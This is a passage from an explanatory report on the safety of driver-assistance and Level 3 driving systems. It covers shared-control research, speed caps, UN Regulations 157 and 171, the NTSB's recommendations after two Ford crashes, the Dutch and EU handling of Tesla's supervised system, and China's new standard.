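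After each trial, participants rated how much in control they had felt. Slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control, the opposite of what George and colleagues had expected. They suggest that a late reaction needs a bigger correction, which feels more like being in charge. Complacency is another possible explanation, but it fits badly with the comparison between the two methods, because participants reacted faster under shared control and also tended to report more control. The result could also be chance. The researchers tested 15 predicted links between feelings and behaviour, and even if no links existed, 15 independent tests would produce at least one result this strong about one time in five.

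Only one of those 15 predictions held. Participants who fought the wheel less felt more strongly that the car understood their intentions, although the software followed a fixed path regardless of what they intended. Carmakers could therefore tune a wheel to feel cooperative without making the car more responsive to its driver's reasons. Participants also felt responsible for the driving under both methods, apparently because the researchers had told them they were.

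The participants were students and researchers at the university, aged 23 to 36. They drove for about 14 minutes in total and experienced a failure in every automated trial, so the study did not test whether shared control keeps people alert over months without a failure. The automation was deliberately simple, and George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary evidence for their method of measuring control rather than as general findings about drivers.

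Shared control should help most when the car steers wrongly, as at Mountain View. Both Fords stayed in their lanes but failed to brake, and drivers could not have felt that failure through the steering wheel. Shared control could have helped them only indirectly, by making them watch the road in order to steer. Simply holding the wheel made no evident difference in the Volvo test-track experiment, so drivers would have to put real effort into steering. That effort is the main drawback of shared control, since drivers buy these systems to do less.

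### Limiting where and how fast the system runs

A carmaker can leave the driver supervising but restrict the system to places where errors are rarer or easier to correct. Ford already restricts BlueCruise to certain roads. Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* that it works on 97% of American and Canadian highways that have no junctions or traffic lights. A similar limit on Autopilot would have prevented its use at Williston and Delray Beach, where lorries crossed the car's path, and at the junction in Key Largo.

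It would not have prevented either Ford crash, because both happened on motorways. A limit on speed is more useful there. The table uses the stopping condition from the discussion of takeover times, assuming braking at 7 m/s² and a stopped car that first becomes visible 150 metres ahead.

| Speed | Braking distance | Time left to start braking |
|---|---|---|
| 75 mph | 80 m | 2.1 s |
| 65 mph | 60 m | 3.1 s |
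| 55 mph | 43 m | 4.3 s |
| 45 mph | 29 m | 6.0 s |

Slowing from 75 to 65 mph gives the driver one more second, about as much as drivers in the takeover experiments gained from practice. In the 2022 Mach-E, capping the hands-free mode at 65 mph would also have kept it below the speeds at which the cruise control ignores stationary vehicles.

The same idea can be a general rule that limits the car's speed according to how far ahead its sensors can detect. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs the approval of a type of Level 3 system, requires each manufacturer to declare a top speed based on how far ahead the car can reliably recognise a target. The maximum speed at any moment must also allow for current conditions, such as the weather. No engineering obstacle prevents carmakers from doing the same at Level 2.

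An even simpler restriction is to keep emergency braking on whenever the automation is steering. This hardly inconveniences the driver, but it would not have changed either Ford crash, because both drivers had left the braking on.

Speed caps annoy people, and a car doing 55 mph in 75 mph traffic is itself a hazard. Drivers may switch the system off and drive at the speed they like.

Extra time also helps only if the driver is watching the road. The San Antonio driver had roughly nine and a half seconds to start braking but did not. Restricting a system to the easiest roads may even make supervising duller and errors rarer, and both make people watch less.

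### Giving the driver time

Level 3 cars don't require continuous supervision, so they must handle the driving until the driver is ready to take over. The United Nations regulation allows this only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Its first version capped the speed at 60 km/h (37 mph). Since January 2023 the cap has been 130 km/h (81 mph), but a car that goes above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes by itself when making an automatic stop.

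When the car reaches a limit, it issues a takeover request and carries on driving. The regulation sets out what happens next:

- At the start, the driver gets a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. Any film or game on the car's own screens stops.
- Within four seconds, the request must become more insistent and, if the car is moving, include a warning she can feel.
- If she has not responded, the car begins to stop itself, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request unless there is a severe failure. It puts on its hazard lights and aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s².

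Ten seconds is long compared with the takeover experiments, where the average was under three. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 while stopping at 4 m/s², so it may have to drive itself for more than half a kilometre after detecting that the driver needs to take over. When a limit is known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before reaching it.

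The regulation also meets de Winter and colleagues' objection to emergency handovers, because the car itself must deal with an obstacle in its path. The car must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which the system operates. If a collision is imminent, it must brake as hard as necessary or swerve.

The driver can read, but she must still stay awake and in her seat with her belt on. The car must keep detecting signs that she is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it has not confirmed at least two such signs in the past 30 seconds, it warns her, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request.

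After the driver takes over, the car must not switch automatically to lane centring or cruise control, because that switch could leave her unsure how much of the driving is hers. Emergency braking stays on.

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) records an amendment that restricts routine lane changes to roads where the car can assess and handle the speed of approaching vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposal to exempt lane-keeping systems approved under a separate UN regulation on automated driving.

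#### Whether this only moves the handover

A driver still has to take over when the system asks, and one who has been reading for forty minutes knows less about the traffic than one who was supposed to be watching it. After she responds to the request, the regulation lets the system switch off once she is holding the wheel and the car confirms that she is attentive, for example because she is looking at the road. Drivers can hold the wheel and look at the road before they understand a complicated situation, so the ten seconds give less protection to a driver who grabs the wheel too soon than to one who does nothing.

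The automatic stop also carries a risk. If the car cannot reach a hard shoulder, it may stop in its lane, and both Fords hit a car that had stopped in its lane.

The most serious remaining difficulty is silent failure, in which the car does not detect that it has a problem. Every protection in the regulation depends on that detection. If a Level 3 car misses a stopped lorry, it will not issue a request to take over, and the driver may be reading. Level 3 is therefore safer than supervised driving only if the car misses far fewer hazards than a supervised system does, enough to make up for losing the driver as a check. This is a good reason to start with slow traffic in fine weather, although few people will pay much for a system that works only in those conditions.

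#### The Level 3 cars that people could buy

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot was the only certified Level 3 system available to American drivers, according to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. In Germany it cost €6,000 to €9,000. electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026) reports that the system worked on motorways at up to 95 km/h (59 mph), in good weather and with another vehicle ahead. In the United States the limit was about 40 mph.

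Mercedes has left Drive Pilot out of the 2026 S-Class. WardsAuto reports that American buyers will get a supervised system instead, while the company develops a later Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph and tests driverless prototypes in Abu Dhabi.

BMW has also dropped its Level 3 option from the updated 7 Series. Its head of development said in March 2026 that demand was too low to make such systems profitable (S&P Global, 2026). Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, reports that BMW was still developing the technology in November. Stellantis, the maker of Jeep and Peugeot, shelved its own programme in 2025.

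Other companies are going ahead with Level 3. Ford plans to offer it in 2028 on highways, under defined conditions and with a driver who must take over when prompted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *At CES, Automakers Push Software-Defined Vehicles and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It will be an optional extra, starting with cars on a new low-cost electric platform that will also be used for a pickup priced at about $30,000. That would be a large change from selling Level 3 only on luxury saloons.

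*«Κενό γράμμα» η υπόσχεση για αυτοκίνητα χωρίς οδηγό έως το 2028* (2026), a summary of a Reuters analysis in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, reports that General Motors aims to offer eyes-off driving in a Cadillac by 2028 and that Honda aims to offer it some time after 2027. It also reports that China has approved its first Level 3 cars.

It also reports a McKinsey estimate that developing a Level 3 system can cost up to $1.5 billion, nearly twice as much as Level 2. Carmakers worry about liability as well, because responsibility moves from the driver to the manufacturer while the system is on. That liability is a cost to the company, but it is an advantage when assigning blame, because the people who decide what the car can detect would also answer for what it misses.

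### Taking the driver out of the supervising role

One way to avoid relying on the driver as a supervisor is to have the person drive and the car intervene only in an emergency. This uses much the same sensors as partial automation but reverses the roles. In both arrangements, a crash usually requires the person and the machine to miss the same hazard. Reversing the roles makes this less likely because people miss fewer hazards when steering than when supervising, and a machine's monitoring does not decline over long uneventful periods.

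The crash studies described earlier support this option better than they support lane centring. However, it gives a tired driver no relief on a long journey, and it can't protect a driver from a hazard that emergency braking misses, such as a stopped car on a motorway at night.

#### Why Google gave up on supervised driving

Google chose the opposite course after trying partial automation on its own staff. *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), by the Google project that later became Waymo, describes the trial. In autumn 2012, employees who did not work on the technology borrowed automated Lexus cars for the motorway part of their commute. Google told them the system was at an early stage and that they had to pay attention all the time. They signed forms promising to do so and knew a camera was recording them.

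They liked the cars, and one woman found that she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. But people soon stopped watching the road. While the car was travelling at 65 mph, one man turned round to search the back seat for his laptop so that he could charge his phone. Lincoln Daily News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature* reports that others napped or put on make-up, and quotes Waymo's then chief executive, John Krafcik, calling the results "pretty scary".

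Google considered features to keep drivers engaged, but decided that getting bored people to pay attention was probably as hard as getting a car to drive itself. Krafcik later told an audience in Frankfurt that the problem grew as the system improved, because people became "too comfortable, too quickly", according to Business Insider.

Google published anecdotes rather than counts, and it was explaining a business decision that it had made partly to help people who cannot drive. Still, the company had seen motorway automation as a quick way into the market, so the trial led it away from an easier product. The later field trials published counts, and they found much the same behaviour in people who had bought or borrowed ordinary cars.

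Full automation removes the problem of the inattentive driver because nobody has to watch the road. Nobody is there to catch the car's mistakes either, so it has to be able to reach a safe stop from any situation. George and colleagues cite early evidence that driverless services have fewer crashes of certain types. Those services run only where their operators choose, so they are of little use for a trip from Houston to a village in Maine.

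#### The case for supervised systems as a step

Carmakers can reply that drivers want help now. Supervised systems are cheap enough for ordinary cars, and they make long journeys less tiring, as Google's volunteers found. They also produce data, and Ford says it uses data from BlueCruise to train and test its next systems. Ford calls BlueCruise a "convenience feature" that follows industry standards, and it does not claim that the car can drive alone.

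Supervised systems do make driving more comfortable, but some of that comfort probably comes from drivers doing less of the watching that the systems depend on. A supervised system is also cheaper partly because the driver, not the company, is expected to deal with whatever it misses.

Supervised systems make the handover harder than Level 3 does, because the car can hand over at any moment, without a request or a waiting period, and in field trials many drivers were not engaged. Fleetpoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy* argues the opposite, that supervised systems avoid the difficult handover of Level 3 by keeping the driver engaged at all times.

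Data from supervised driving may well lead to better cars. But as the calculation of rescue rates showed, a car that improves gradually can pass through a stage in which it still needs a driver to catch its errors but makes them too rarely to keep her alert. People in other cars share the risk during that stage without having agreed to it.

Skipping supervised systems would also lead to more deaths if they prevent crashes while driverless cars are being developed. The crash studies did not settle whether they do. Tesla's figures, if reliable, are a reason to keep supervised systems on sale in the meantime. Without those figures, most of the proven safety benefit is available from emergency braking, which works while the driver keeps their hands on the wheel.

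## What regulators require

A carmaker can sell a Level 2 system in the United States without showing it to a regulator first. In the European Union, an authority has to approve the system beforehand, and China will apply a mandatory standard from 1 January 2027.

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must an authority approve the system before sale? | No, the maker certifies its own cars | Yes | Yes, under the new standard |
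| Must the car monitor the driver? | No federal requirement | Yes, and it must stop if she never responds | A draft would have locked out drivers who kept looking away |
| May hands leave the wheel? | No federal rule against it | On motorways, and elsewhere only by exemption | A draft treated repeated hands-off driving as misuse |
| What must the car record? | Speed and similar data, but not the automation | The state of its safety systems before a crash | The standard includes recording requirements |
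| What may the maker call it? | States can bring false-advertising cases | Makers should avoid terms that national authorities find misleading | The ministry wants to curb claims such as "zero takeover" |

### The United States

American carmakers certify that their own cars meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards. There is no federal performance standard for partial automation, so carmakers have nothing to certify about it. According to the NTSB, this is why Ford could let drivers switch off emergency braking while BlueCruise was steering.

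If NHTSA suspects a defect, it can investigate and seek a recall, as it did with Autopilot. Tesla filed that recall 28 months after the investigation began. NHTSA had no standard for how cars must check a driver's attention, so it reviewed 956 crashes. With such a standard, an inspector could have tested one car instead.

The closest thing to a performance rule is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, the emergency-braking standard due in September 2029 that the NTSB used in its San Antonio calculation. It requires a car to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle only at speeds up to 62 mph, though many people use partial automation at higher speeds. It does not cover lane centring or driver monitoring.

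#### The NTSB's recommendations of 2026

After the two Ford crashes, the NTSB (2026) sent six new recommendations to the Department of Transportation, NHTSA and Ford, and asked for replies within 90 days.

| Recipient | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines for makers of Level 2 systems, including a top speed for the automation based on what the whole system can handle |
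| NHTSA | Require Level 2 cars to notify their maker of any crash that it must report |
| NHTSA | Require crash recorders to store whether the automation was available and engaged, what alerts it gave and any faults |
| NHTSA | Require driver monitoring that adds up short glances away, recognises a phone held in the line of sight and times its alerts to keep glances short |
| Ford | Improve driver monitoring in new vehicles in the same ways |
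| Ford | In new vehicles, allow BlueCruise only with emergency braking on, and set speed margins that limit speeding |

The NTSB wants driver monitoring and data recording to become compulsory, but it asks only for guidelines on the automation's top speed, and carmakers could ignore them. For a hazard like Ford's 65 mph cut-off, a speed cap seems more important to require than monitoring, because a driver can't be expected to know about the cut-off and a cap would work whether or not she was watching.

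Both recommendations to Ford concern new vehicles, so they would not change the Mach-Es already on the road. Tesla's recall showed, however, that a carmaker can use a software update to change cars it has already sold.

Earlier recommendations give little reason to expect quick action. In 2017 the NTSB asked the Department of Transportation to define what data automated cars should record, and asked NHTSA to have carmakers record it and to collect the number of miles people drive with the systems on. The NTSB has now closed all three requests as "unacceptable action" and replaced them. None of the new recommendations covers mileage, so even if NHTSA adopted them all, outsiders would still be unable to calculate a crash rate.

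The NTSB also repeated its 2022 request that new cars detect alcohol-impaired drivers and prevent or limit their driving. Such a system might have done more to prevent the Philadelphia crash than any change to BlueCruise.

### The European rules

European authorities approve most Level 2 systems under *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The regulation came into force in September 2024 and calls these systems "driver control assistance systems". The manufacturer has to describe the system's design and limits. The authority then audits the documents and tests the car on a track and on public roads. The manufacturer must keep monitoring the system after sale.

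Some of the requirements bear directly on what went wrong in the Ford crashes:

- The car must have emergency braking, and the automation may not suppress it.
- The driver may not set a default margin above the speed limit. When the limit falls, the system must lower its own maximum speed to match, although the maker may let the driver reject the change.
- The maker must describe what the system can detect. If there is a limit that the system cannot recognise for itself, the maker must convince the authority that this is safe.

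The speed rule might have slowed the Ford in Philadelphia if the car had read the temporary signs and its driver had not refused. Under the rule on limits, an engineer at the authority should learn about a limit like the 65 mph cut-off before any customer encounters it. The driver may still never hear of it, because although makers must supply educational materials, the regulation's introduction acknowledges that nobody can guarantee drivers will read or understand them.

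The car must check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, that her eyes are on the road, or both. If they are not, it must warn her, and if she never responds, it must stop. The regulation's introduction, apparently informed by research on trust, notes that drivers supervise a better system less closely. It also acknowledges that monitoring cannot yet detect when a driver is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

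Another clause requires the system's actions to remain controllable, taking into account how long a driver may need to react. This fits a car that suddenly steers towards a barrier, as at Mountain View, but it fits San Antonio less well because the danger there came from something the car did not do.

#### Hands-free driving under the UN rules

In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed amendments that would let cars start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel on motorways but would have to keep them on it elsewhere, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety campaign group in Brussels. GlobalAutoRegs records that Norway's representative welcomed the better driver monitoring but worried that the other changes would bring these systems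 too close to automated driving.

A further proposal in April would allow hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h on roads that resemble motorways (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement* (2026)). Britain and Japan have asked to pause this work until there is more experience with the systems the rules already allow, according to ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*.

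### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the first such approval in Europe. The system does not meet all of Regulation 171, so RDW also had to use Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, an exemption for new technology. The Next Web (2026) is therefore only partly right to describe this as an approval under Regulation 171.

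*ADAS L2 developments*, a presentation by two RDW officials (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), contrasts older systems, which sense, plan and act in separate stages, with "end-to-end" systems, in which one large machine-learning model turns sensor data directly into control signals. Engineers cannot always hold such a model to fixed limits, and a repeated test may not give the same result. The manufacturer therefore has to state which rules its technology cannot meet and prove that the technology is at least as safe as if it met them.

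RDW ran more than 1,000 tests of its own over 18 months and checked how Tesla had collected and analysed its data. It also used data from 1.8 million km of European driving with the system, according to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. ETSC points to a Reuters report that Tesla had shown European regulators misleading safety data. RDW says that it did not rely on Tesla's information alone, but that it cannot publish everything it received because some is commercially sensitive.

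Dutch drivers using Tesla's partially automated system may take their hands off the wheel on ordinary roads as well as motorways. Sensors check that their eyes are on the road and that their hands are free to take over. A driver who keeps failing the check cannot use the system for a while. Tesla must report on the system every month instead of every year.

RDW first said that this strict monitoring made the system safer than other driver assistance systems. In a later explanation, it called the system "at least as safe", which is all the exemption requires. That claim is easier to defend, since nobody has measured how much such alerts reduce inattention.

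By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had covered about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". RDW does not define "relevant incidents". The distance averages only about 600 km per car, too little for most owners to have grown used to the system.

RDW warns that the European and American versions of the software are not comparable. If so, Tesla's favourable collision figures from North America and the NHTSA inquiries that ETSC cites against the European system are both weaker evidence about that system than they seem.

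#### Finland's doubts

Other EU countries could recognise the Dutch approval at once or wait for an EU-wide decision. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), published its concerns in unusual detail. It viewed the system positively overall and thought the car often made safer decisions than a person. But it also said that the main way to manage the system's risks was for the driver to monitor it and intervene, and it was not yet satisfied that drivers could do this.

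A driver with her hands in her lap has to move them to the wheel before she can steer. The wheel may be turning at the time, and in some Teslas it has an unusual shape that is harder to grip. Traficom considered the case of a car making a sudden mistake at speed on a slippery road. It concluded that the driver would have to anticipate errors, because the software sometimes reacts faster than a person can. This suggests that reacting to errors may not be enough.

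Traficom also looked at the speed offset, a setting that let the driver allow the car to exceed the detected limit by up to 50%. Tesla argued that a car that keeps strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic, and that the software sometimes misreads the limit. On an 80 km/h road, the setting would permit up to 120 km/h. Braking at 7 m/s², the car would then need 79 metres to stop instead of 35. The car adapts to the traffic, so it would not necessarily drive that fast, but Traficom expected many Finns to use the setting to speed.

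Finland has since recognised the approval.

#### The vote in Brussels

Sweden's transport administration said the EU should not approve the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits, and France raised similar concerns, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*. Tesla then agreed with Germany to limit the excess to 10%. On the 80 km/h road, a car could therefore travel at 88 km/h, with a braking distance of 43 metres.

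By late November twelve EU countries allowed the system, Italy being the latest. An EU-wide approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 members, representing at least 65% of the population. Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026), from a French magazine for Tesla owners, adds up the possible support:

| Countries in favour | Number | Share of EU population |
|---|---|---|
| The twelve that already allow the system | 12 | 28.6% |
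| The twelve and Germany | 13 | 47.1% |
| The twelve, Germany and France | 14 | 62.4% |
| Needed | 15 | 65% |

The twelve countries that recognised the Dutch decision do not have to vote for EU approval. Germany says it supports approval. TechCentral.ie reports that France will not authorise the system as it stands, but Tesla Mag says the French government has not made its position public. France has 15.3% of the EU's population and could not block approval alone, but without its vote Tesla would need the support of countries with more than three-quarters of the remaining population.

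The committee that decides on EU-wide approval of Tesla's system did not vote in June or October. It then postponed a further meeting to 15 December 2026 (Reuters, *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*, 2026). Members may vote that day, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December. The European Commission has said that Tesla must make further safety changes before an EU-wide approval (Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, 2026).

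If the committee rejects the system, the Dutch approval would end after six months, along with every national approval based on it, according to the Danish road authority, cited by TechCentral.ie. If the committee approves the system, the Commission must also adapt the general rules to the new technology. Traficom expects that to take about two years, after which any carmaker could use the technology.

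### China's mandatory standard

According to Li's *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released* (2026), 70% of the new passenger cars sold in China so far in 2026 have Level 2 systems, and over 30% have systems that also follow a navigation route. Until now, no mandatory standard has covered these systems.

In 2024, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began work on a national safety standard for level-2 driver assistance systems, and it published a draft in September 2025. In the draft, it stated that these systems are not autonomous and that drivers must stay engaged. The ministry wanted to stop carmakers from blurring the difference between driver assistance and autonomous driving with phrases such as "zero takeover", according to China Daily's *China proposes national safety standards for level-2 driver assistance systems*.

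The ministry announced the final standard, GB 47955-2026, on 2 July 2026. It sets separate requirements for systems that keep to one lane, systems that can change lanes and systems that follow a route. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* (2026) reports that assessors will test cars on tracks and roads and review the maker's documents. The standard also covers data recording, owner's manuals and user training.

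A Chinese draft from April would have stopped drivers from restarting the system for a time after they repeatedly took their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road. This comes from Machine Herald (2026), an automated news site that summarises other outlets. The final text may differ, but if it keeps this penalty, China will use much the same one as the Dutch approval.

### What a maker may call the system

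American officials objected to Tesla's product names long before the company changed any of them. *Tesla Full Self-Driving Comes Out Of Beta, But Must Be Supervised* (Stumpf, 2024) reports that the NTSB's chair called the company's branding "misleading and irresponsible" and that California's Department of Motor Vehicles filed a false-advertising complaint. Tesla has since dropped the name Autopilot for its basic system after legal disputes, but it still sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in the United States, according to Daily Sabah's *Tesla renames FSD to 'Assisted Driving' in Europe after criticism*.

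Tesla renamed the same product Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe in October 2026. The introduction to Regulation 171 gave it some reason to, but it only advises makers not to advertise with terms that national authorities have found misleading. The pressure came from the pending vote. Germany's transport minister had called the old name "somewhat misleading", and Tesla offered the new one while seeking German support. RDW has approved the new name for the car's display, manual and other information for drivers.

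Britain will reserve words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" for vehicles authorised under its Automated Vehicles Act, probably from 7 January 2027 (TechRadar's *Tesla forced to rename 'misleading' Full Self-Driving technology* (2026)).

The IIHS surveys described earlier suggest that a better name would help most with people who have never used the system. For an owner whose car has driven faultlessly for six months, that experience is stronger evidence of what the system can do than its name is.

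### Approval before sale or correction afterwards

When an authority must approve a system, someone other than the maker examines what drivers will have to do before the public uses it. This works well for faults visible in the design, such as a 50% speed offset, an emergency brake that drivers can turn off, or a cruise control that does not respond to stopped cars. A competent examiner can find these before anyone is hurt. A maker that needs approval also has a reason to accept changes. Tesla accepted a lower offset and a new name in Europe within months of the Dutch approval.

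Approval is much weaker against rare errors. The 1.8 million km of European driving that RDW used is about 1.1 million miles. Suppose that the cars had no major collision in all that distance. At the usual 95% confidence level, their true collision rate could still be as high as

3 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 2.7 per million miles

Tesla's figure for its manually driven cars in North America is 0.51, so a perfect record over that distance could not rule out a rate five times as high. RDW's track tests add evidence about particular hazards, but they cannot substitute for more miles of driving.

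A test driver cannot show how an owner will behave after eight months with the car. Over-reliance takes time to develop, and a person testing a car for an authority is less likely to develop it because their job is to be suspicious of the car.

Carmakers can add that people may die while officials deliberate, though that depends on a safety benefit that the crash studies have not established.

Regulators who correct problems after cars go on sale can use evidence that isn't available at approval, from millions of ordinary drivers over several years. They can act on problems that no one foresaw, and a software update can reach every car. But other road users bear the risk while the evidence accumulates, and American regulators who take this approach lack data they need. Manufacturers don't learn of every crash, recorders in the cars don't capture what the automation was doing, and nobody has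 to report mileage.

Regulators can both require approval and monitor cars afterward. The Dutch decision, for example, requires monthly reports after approval. But Europe is poorly equipped for that monitoring. ETSC points out that Europe has no counterpart to the NTSB, so if a hands-free car kills someone in Rotterdam, no independent European body will reconstruct the crash and publish what the driver was looking at.

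Some dangers appear only with long use, so an authority could approve a system for a limited number of cars and extend the approval to more cars once the first drivers had used it for a year. A provisional approval in one country could have served as such a trial. Instead, eleven more countries had joined by 19 November, when Dutch owners had used the approved system for less than eight months.
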